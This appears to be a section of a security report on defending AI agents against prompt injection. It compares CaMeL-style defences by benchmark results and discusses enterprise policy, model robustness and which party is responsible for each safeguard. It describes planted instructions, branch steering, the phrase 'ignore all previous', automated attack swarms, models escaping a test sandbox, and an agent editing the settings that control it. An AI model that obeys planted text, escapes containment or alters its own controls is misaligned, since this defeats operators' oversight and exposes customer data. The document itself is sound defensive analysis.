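| ReplanInject | None | 68.1% / 12.9% | 20.2% / 58.9% | $0.013 |
| ReplanInject | CaMeL | 0.0% / 0.0% | 9.8% / 8.8% | $0.063 |
| ReplanInject | FIDES | 0.1% / 0.0% | 5.1% / 3.3% | $0.032 |
| ReplanInject | FIDES with approvals | 6.5% / 6.0% | 36.6% / 75.2% | $0.038 |
| ReplanInject | Progent | 33.1% / 7.0% | 35.4% / 55.7% | About $0.027 |
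| ReplanInject | Trident | 4.1% / 3.4% | 54.2% / 64.4% | $0.102 |

The attack figures assume that the user grants every approval request. If the user refuses every request that shows the attacker's action, no attack on ReplanInject succeeds against Trident or against FIDES with approvals. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggested that few users are that careful, so a busy help desk should expect results closer to those in the table.

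CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stopped almost every attack but completed few ReplanInject tasks. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs, counting runs both with and without an attack. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the plan needed.

Both systems did better in earlier tests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%, and FIDES's researchers reached about 50% with an older model. Models, policies and software versions differ between the tests, so it is hard to say which figures are more typical. Trident's researchers also designed the benchmark on which Trident does best. But CaMeL's low score on ReplanInject is expected from its design, because CaMeL writes the plan before it reads the content the plan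 should depend on.

With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more ReplanInject tasks under attack than Trident did (75.2% compared with 64.4%). It did this by letting its planner read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of runs, after which the user's review was the only check. Trident requires even approved calls to comply with the root policy. A company that trusts its reviewers might reasonably prefer FIDES, which also costs less.

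Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence. Every system in the table reduced the number of tasks that model completed without measurably improving its security on AgentDojo, though attacks on ReplanInject still succeeded 12.9% of the time. The researchers left out the newest models because developers train them to resist such attacks. The table is therefore a better guide to what each design gives up than to how much protection it would add to a current model.

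With GPT-4.1, Trident cost about eight times as much per run as the undefended agent, and a ReplanInject run took 34 seconds on average. Ten cents and half a minute per run are acceptable for a ticket that would otherwise take an employee several minutes, but not for each of millions of trivial requests.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it may discover a problem only after most of the plan has run. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a security alert and may disconnect a computer from the network. Company policy requires approval before any disconnection. If the plan contains no approval step, CaMeL will block the disconnection, but only after the agent has spent time and money on the investigation.

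CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. It labels each point with the tools called so far and the origin of each value. A model checker, which is a program that examines every path through such a map, then looks for paths that break a rule. The rules use temporal logic, which can express order and eventual outcomes. A help desk could require that

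Always(refund ⇒ approval already given)

or that every ticket the agent opens is eventually closed or passed to an employee. CaMeL has no natural way to express the second rule, because no single tool call breaks it.

If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns it as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes the problem to the privileged model, which repairs the plan and tries again up to a fixed limit. This feedback is safer than an error message during a run because the agent has not yet read any outside text that an attacker could use to influence the repair.

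CaMeLoT can't determine how many times a loop will run, so it allows for any number. It therefore doesn't miss violations inside loops, but it may reject some safe plans. Rules about actual values, such as whether this customer may read this record, still need CaMeL's checks during the run. A model can also extract rules from the user's request, but those rules need more care because if the model extracts one incorrectly, a formally correct check of it gives false confidence.

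### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Many useful requests leave part of the plan to outside content. An employee who tells the support agent to "sort out this ticket" wants the ticket to determine what happens next. CaMeL's plan can include branches for anticipated possibilities, but it can't include a step for a problem that nobody expected.

Trident performs worse when the content the agent reads determines more of what the agent should do. In 18 ReplanInject tasks, the content determines which actions the agent should take and how many. Trident completed only 22.0–41.4% of these tasks under attack, depending on the model. In three tasks, the user simply tells the agent to do what a document says, and between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks on these tasks succeeded when the user approved everything. No policy can always separate the user's wishes from the attacker's in such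 a task, because the user has asked the agent to follow the document's instructions.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a more severe version of this problem. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. This is impressive for an agent whose planner never sees the screen, but few companies would accept that loss of performance for general office work.

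The alternative is to give agents narrower jobs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, praises a paper in which 11 researchers recommend patterns that stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. This may restrict companies less than it seems to. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had already fixed their agent's sequence of tasks, and such agents should lose relatively little under CaMeL.

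### False data that changes no instruction

These designs protect the plan from outside instructions, but they don't check whether outside information is true. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. FIDES would send that summary as planned.

False information can also determine which part of a plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". Misleading content on a web page can cause the model that reads the screen to misinterpret it, so the agent follows a branch that the planner wrote but that serves the attacker. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation. Such checks make an attack harder but don't guarantee it will fail.

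For the help desk, the simplest example is a customer who lies. If the plan issues a refund whenever the ticket reports a double charge, a customer can get one with a false report that contains nothing resembling an attack. The plan should look for the second charge in the payment database and use the ticket only to find the right month. A company can often protect a branch by basing it on a record that the person who benefits can't write to. If no such record exists, the action needs a limit or an employee's judgement.

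### Obstacles to enterprise use

Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, list several obstacles to using CaMeL in a company. The first is that CaMeL trusts the user's request, so if an employee pastes in text from a phishing message, CaMeL would treat it as the employee's own words. They propose screening requests for suspicious links and phrases such as "ignore all previous", but like other filters for known phrases, this can miss attacks that are worded differently. Their proposal to label uploaded files as a separate source is stronger, because a policy can then keep data from those files out of payments or external emails, however the data is worded.

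The second obstacle is the number of policies. CaMeL needs a policy function for each tool, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. Different teams will write similar rules in inconsistent ways, with nobody responsible for the whole set. Tallam and Miller recommend a central policy language with reusable rules, such as one that limits sharing to the company's own domain. CaMeL's creators also acknowledge that policies take work to write and maintain. The number of policies is probably the most serious obstacle, because a missing or careless rule removes protection without causing a visible error.

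They also say that a second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that ten emails could take more than ten seconds to process. Their speed and price figures are for GPT-4 and are now out of date. In Trident's more recent AgentDojo tests, CaMeL cost 2.8 times as much as the undefended agent with GPT-4.1 and 1.4 times as much with Sonnet 4.5. Companies can reduce the cost by reusing plans for common requests and reading structured data with ordinary code. Tallam and Miller report that these two measures save up to 50%, but the figure comes from internal tests they don't describe.

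Information about secret data can leak without passing through a labelled value, for example through how many times a loop runs, whether an error occurs or how long a step takes. CaMeL's strict mode helps with loops, and a company can cap their length. These leaks matter when an agent handles medical or financial records and also uses services that outsiders can observe. For most help desks, controlling who can receive an email is a higher priority.

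Tallam and Miller would relax CaMeL's rules according to risk. The agent could read open data after a basic check and change the user's own files after a quick confirmation, but sending money or external email would require full checks and stronger approval. This would let the agent complete more tasks, though they did not test it on CaMeL. Data the agent reads in one step may end up in an email later, so the labels have to stay on the data even when the policy doesn't restrict the read.

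Labels must also be preserved when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an instruction that is planted in a database and passes from one agent to the next. A test of Trident used a coordinator and several specialist agents, all sharing one monitor and one set of budgets. Without a defence, planted text reached the coordinator in 17 of 90 attacked runs. With Trident, the only text reaching the coordinator in 90 runs that matched the planted text was a set of dates that the user had also given. This was a single small test, and it depended on every agent using the same monitor, which is difficult to arrange when the agents come from different vendors.

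## Who should enforce the boundary: model developer, framework, application or operator

Four parties usually shape how a model's output becomes a real action. A model developer trains the model, a framework's maintainers write the loop around it, an application developer chooses the tools, and an operator runs the application with real accounts and data. At the invented help desk, the company is both application developer and operator. If a planted instruction leads the support agent to email a customer's payment history to a stranger, each party can blame another. The model followed the planted instruction, the framework executed the call to send the email, the application let the model choose any recipient, and the operator gave the account access to every customer.

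### The case for distrusting all model output

Microsoft's security researchers blame the Semantic Kernel flaws on the framework and its tools. They write that the model turned language into tool calls as designed, and that the weakness lay in how the framework trusted the result. They conclude that developers should treat any parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled. They start with frameworks because many agents share them, so one mistake can affect them all.

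*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reaches the same rule by comparison with operating systems. A kernel must handle any system call safely, even one from a hostile program, and the paper holds the software around a model to that standard. The argument doesn't depend on why a model might propose a harmful action, so it covers planted instructions, mistakes and bad goals.

The argument should also hold whichever model the company uses, which matters for frameworks because their maintainers can't know which model a developer will connect. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injection attacks on five models writing compliance documents. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o and between 83.8% and 89.7% against three small open-weight models. All but Sonnet 5 are old, but a framework that is safe only with a recent, well-trained model doesn't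 protect anyone who runs a small one to save money.

The main evidence in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is a table of eleven attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. The table matches each attack to the security principles that the product violated.

| Principle | Attacks that involved a violation |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow: data goes only where the policy allows | 11 |
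| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation: a monitor checks every action | 3 |
| Tamper resistance: an attacker can't alter the trusted parts | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 |

The smaller counts are approximate. For example, the paper's description of the attack on ChatGPT's memory mentions least privilege, but the table does not count it there. The information flow result is firmer because the table and the descriptions agree on all eleven attacks. The sample isn't random, since most of the attacks come from the security blog Embrace the Red, which is one of the paper's listed affiliations.

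That result supports enforcement outside the model, but it doesn't show that the framework can do all the enforcement. Whether data has gone to the wrong place depends on who may see it, and LangGraph's maintainers don't know which customers may see which payment records. The paper leaves the policy to an authorised user, an administrator or the application developer, and requires only that outside content can't widen what it allows.

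### The case for leaving safety to the application

A framework's maintainers can reply that they make a general-purpose tool. Shell access is dangerous in a help-desk agent but necessary in a coding agent, and only the application developer knows which one they are building. Existing software often divides the work this way. LangGraph leaves authentication to the company that hosts it, and the MCP specification calls for each server to check what its callers may do.

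Microsoft's *Open Source Bounty Program* pays up to $15,000 for flaws in Microsoft Agent Framework and several other projects, but usually nothing for flaws in sample code or applications that users create, users' configuration mistakes, or problems that a change to the documentation can solve. Semantic Kernel and AutoGen are outside the programme, though reports about them may qualify for an award under Microsoft's standard policy.

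On 8 June 2026, Microsoft added an exclusion for unsafe checkpoint loading in Agent Framework when the attacker must already be able to write to the checkpoint store. Microsoft calls this store "a trusted data channel" and regards a break-in there as a failure of the deployment.

Much of this is fair, since someone who can overwrite a company's checkpoint database has already got past its defences, and Microsoft doesn't set the database password. But the checkpoint flaw that Check Point presented two months later seems to have needed no such access, because the framework itself saved the attacker's text. The exclusion's wording doesn't cover that flaw, but the flaw shows that the store is trustworthy only if everything the framework writes to it is. A loader that accepts only plain data would protect the company in both cases.

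Framework maintainers are still responsible for unsafe sinks, even though the general-tool argument is right about which tools an agent should have. No hotel search needs to run a city name as Python code, so Semantic Kernel's maintainers could have prevented this without knowing anything about hotels. If some applications need a dangerous feature, the framework can keep it off by default and let developers turn it on. Many developers never change defaults, so the maintainers effectively decide for them.

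In November 2025, the bug hunter Joseph Thacker argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that an injection is usually only the way an attack is delivered. Thacker estimates that in about 95% of cases, the real flaw is what the application lets the model do with the malicious output. For example, planted text might make an email assistant leak data through images, web requests or messages it sends. Thacker counts these as three flaws, each with its own fix: the application should stop loading untrusted images automatically, fetch only addresses the user supplied, and get approval before it sends anything.

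The 95% figure comes from experience rather than a count. The distinction is still useful because it shows who can make each repair and which cases nobody can repair this way. Thacker's example is a model that reads security logs and raises alerts. If text in a log causes the model to ignore an attack, the model makes no harmful tool call that a monitor could block. A person could review every log, but then the company would have little use for the model. The main protection here is the model's resistance to planted text.

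### How far better-trained models help

Models' resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed on some attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In July 2026, Schneier reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that single attempts on the security firm Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test the company reported. But it refused the smallest share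 of malicious requests among the models compared in agent tests, so resistance to planted text does not guarantee resistance to a malicious user.

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

For 15 attempts, this gives about 3% for Opus 5 and 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are well above the measured figures, which suggests that successes cluster in certain scenarios. A company could therefore use a model with an excellent average in a workflow where it often fails.

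The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but this result is for Anthropic's own software. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with the earlier Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without added safeguards and 0.5% with them, so most of the protection came from outside the model. A company that connects the same model to LangGraph can't assume it will get those safeguards.

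OpenAI's figures also need care because a buyer who relied on them alone could easily pick the weaker model. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI used both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August results. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against the Sol version of GPT-5.6. Indirect attacks, which matter more for an agent that reads tickets, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against the Luna version. Luna did worse on Gray Swan's benchmark, which measures something different. Attack success within 15 attempts was 43.9% for Luna and 20.0% for Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a failure rate of 2.87% on OpenAI's indirect tests for the newer GPT-6 Sol.

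Tests with human attackers may also understate the risk. In a repeat of the public competition's test, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to IT Brief UK.

Google DeepMind researchers found a similar gap in November 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues) tested seven models on 100 scenarios with automated attackers that adjusted to each failure. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the strongest attacker succeeded.

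| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

These figures overstate the danger to a company in some ways. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the Gemini models, and they gave the attacker a score after every attempt, which an outsider emailing a help desk would not get. The attacker's goal was a harmless but irrelevant tool call, and a model might obey a harmless instruction while refusing to leak payment records. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to separate a model's resistance to planted text from its knowledge of security. They add that someone could combine harmless steps to cause harm.

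The results also changed with the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks by three weaker Gemini models in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts, but it failed in 13 scenarios when Argon itself was the attacker. A model's robustness can therefore decline after deployment because attackers get better models.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two further reasons not to make the model the only boundary. The same request can mean different things in different contexts, so a model can misjudge what its user has authorised even when nobody is attacking it. A model's behaviour can also vary between runs, whereas a monitor applies the same rule to every call.

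Model developers do not claim that training is enough. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. Willison describes a challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email assistant that used Claude Opus 4.6. He takes this as a sign that training works, but still advises against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. That seems right. A robust model may be sufficient protection for an agent that drafts internal summaries, but at a 0.2% success rate, 1,000 hostile tickets would still produce two successful attacks, and either could expose the customer database if there were no other safeguards.

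Most of these tests don't measure a model inside a framework with real tools and checks, which is what a company would run. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses simulated enterprise tasks and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, but PromptArmor sells AI security and so has an interest in alarming results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty for injections against production agent harnesses, so it tested the software around the models as well as the models themselves. Such results would help companies more than another ranking of models.

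### Whether containment can hold a capable model

Some critics make the opposite objection, that models will soon be too capable for any outside control. The July incident at OpenAI partly supports them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, so timely patching could not have prevented it.

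*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the environment had broken three of the paper's principles. A shared package service let the agents bypass the network limits and communicate between supposedly separate runs, and they had more access to the service than they needed to download packages.

This reply is only partly convincing, because listing broken principles after an incident is easier than finding every shared service beforehand, and the paper acknowledges that containment is hard to build on large, general-purpose services. But each of the three problems has a known remedy, and a narrower package service would have given the models less to exploit. The incident supports using several barriers and keeping the software that enforces them small.

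Anthropic's four incidents are weaker evidence for the objection, because a misconfiguration had left the models with no network barrier to get past. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or greater severity.

Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a warning from OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel that allowlists meant to contain an agent have sometimes made attacks easier, because they already approved the commands an attacker needed. In other cases, an agent's output changed the limits of its own sandbox. Similarly, the systems paper describes how the coding agent Amp could edit the settings file that controlled it. Amp's vendor could prevent this for every customer by making the file read-only to the agent.

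The paper also argues that explicit rules enforced outside the model have an advantage over training. These controls can fail, but a company can tell whether a change has made them stricter. If it removes a permission and the monitor works correctly, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked. Retraining gives no such assurance, since a new version of the model may resist one attack better and another worse.

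### Whether to keep agents out of critical work

In 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, concluded that agents are not fit for safety-critical or national security work. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check untrusted code for security problems, a use that vendors advertise. Text planted in the code led the agents to run an attacker's commands on the host, despite the products' protections.

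The institute advises against any agent that reads untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It gives the same advice for agents whose output informs safety-critical decisions or enters an automated process that does not check it. The institute considers human approval an insufficient safeguard because people under time pressure tend to accept what the agent proposes.

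Under these rules, the support agent could not both read tickets and run its own scripts. That restriction is reasonable for the original design, in which the scripts ran in the same environment as the company's credentials. It is harder to justify for a version that uses fixed refund calculations, sees one customer's records at a time and cannot choose the recipient. The demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but it is little evidence of how often attacks would succeed or how much damage they could do to an agent with such narrow rights.

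For critical infrastructure, the institute has the better argument. Thacker's log reader shows why, since limiting a model's tools doesn't help when the model fails to raise an alert. An operator can recover from a wrong refund but might not from a missed attack on a power grid. Until a company can bound the harm from the model's worst answer, it should keep the agent out of the decision or use it only alongside a system that works without the agent.

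### Dividing the work by what each party knows

Most of the disagreement disappears once each party has to enforce only what it knows.

| Party | What it knows | What it should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model was trained and where it fails | Resistance to planted text, with test results for the model alone and with safeguards |
| Framework maintainers | How model output reaches each sink | Strict parsing, safe sinks and loaders, dangerous features off by default, a place to check every call |
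| Application developer | What the agent is for | Narrow tools, arguments set by trusted code, rules for each action |
| Operator | The company's people, data and obligations | Accounts, database roles, network limits, approvers, updates and logs |

A framework can enforce its part of the boundary without knowing the task. For example, a safe checkpoint loader works the same way at a bank and a hotel. Because every tool result passes through the framework, it can also carry labels that show where data came from. It can't decide who may read a payment record. Teams that write their own agent loop, as most of the teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues did, also take on the framework maintainers' work.

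In O'Reilly's purchasing example of this division, the agent must propose a payment as a structured call with a supplier and an amount. Ordinary code rejects anything above $50,000 or to an unregistered supplier, and sends payments above $10,000 to a person. A framework can require the structured call and stop the payment, but only the business can set the dollar limits. If the amount came from an email, the code should compare it with the company's own records, because the model may have accurately copied a false number.

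Some rules need someone to maintain them for years. O'Reilly also describes a 2025 flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. Researchers found an expired web domain on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations and registered it for about five dollars. Agents could then have sent customer data to that domain because it was still on the list. A customer would have had little reason to suspect the list, so Salesforce was responsible for maintaining it.

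Public guidance supports this division, though less explicitly. OWASP's list of risks for agents separates unexpected code execution from misuse of legitimate tools. A framework can prevent much unexpected code execution at its sinks, but preventing tool misuse depends on rules that only the application developer and the operator can write. The NSA's guide to MCP recommends checking for missing fields, excessive sizes and values that make no sense in context. A framework can check for missing fields and excessive sizes using a tool's schema, but judging whether a value makes sense requires someone who understands the tool. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises assuming that an attacker can use every tool the model can call. Acting on that advice is mainly the job of whoever chooses the tools and their permissions.

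Guidance that only ranks the danger is less useful for assigning duties. According to O'Reilly, the US standards agency NIST has called indirect injection generative AI's greatest security flaw, but that label doesn't identify who should fix it. Fogel recommends a more practical test from Meta, which an application developer can apply before writing any code. Without human approval, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Fogel warns that attacks have worked with only two, so the test doesn't replace the other checks.

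### What operators miss when a flaw has no CVE

An operator can help enforce the boundary only if it learns about flaws in the software it runs. Microsoft's notice on the search flaw in Semantic Kernel was useful because it listed the conditions that made an agent vulnerable. An operator could check its own setup against them, then upgrade without rewriting the agent.

The notice also explains how to check for past intrusions. The operator works out when it installed and replaced the vulnerable version, then searches that period for signs such as the agent's process starting unexpected programs or connections. If it finds any, it should change every credential the agent could reach and investigate which data and systems were exposed.

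A fix without a CVE or an advisory can protect an operator that updates regularly, but it gives the operator no reason to investigate whether anyone exploited the flaw before the update. An attacker who copied an API key in March may still be using it in June, after the operator has installed the patch. Without a CVE, scanners may miss the flaw, and CISA has no record in which to note whether it knows of any exploitation, as it did for Semantic Kernel's file-transfer flaw.

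Vendors had individual reasons for issuing no CVE in 2026, but dividing responsibility can also create gaps. If a vendor decides that operators should handle a risk and only mentions it in the documentation, operators may never learn of their new responsibility. Thacker also describes companies treating two reports as duplicates because both mention prompt injection, even though the flaws need different fixes. The company may then neither fix the second flaw nor warn anyone about it.

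Maintainers should publish an advisory whenever they fix an exploitable flaw in a release that people could have installed, including previews. A short delay while customers update is reasonable, but withholding the advisory to avoid helping attackers mostly hurts operators. Anyone can read the changes to an open-source framework, and a skilled attacker can often work out what a patch fixed, while operators have less time to study each release. Maintainers should also list what the framework trusts, such as its checkpoint store, so that operators know what they are responsible for protecting.
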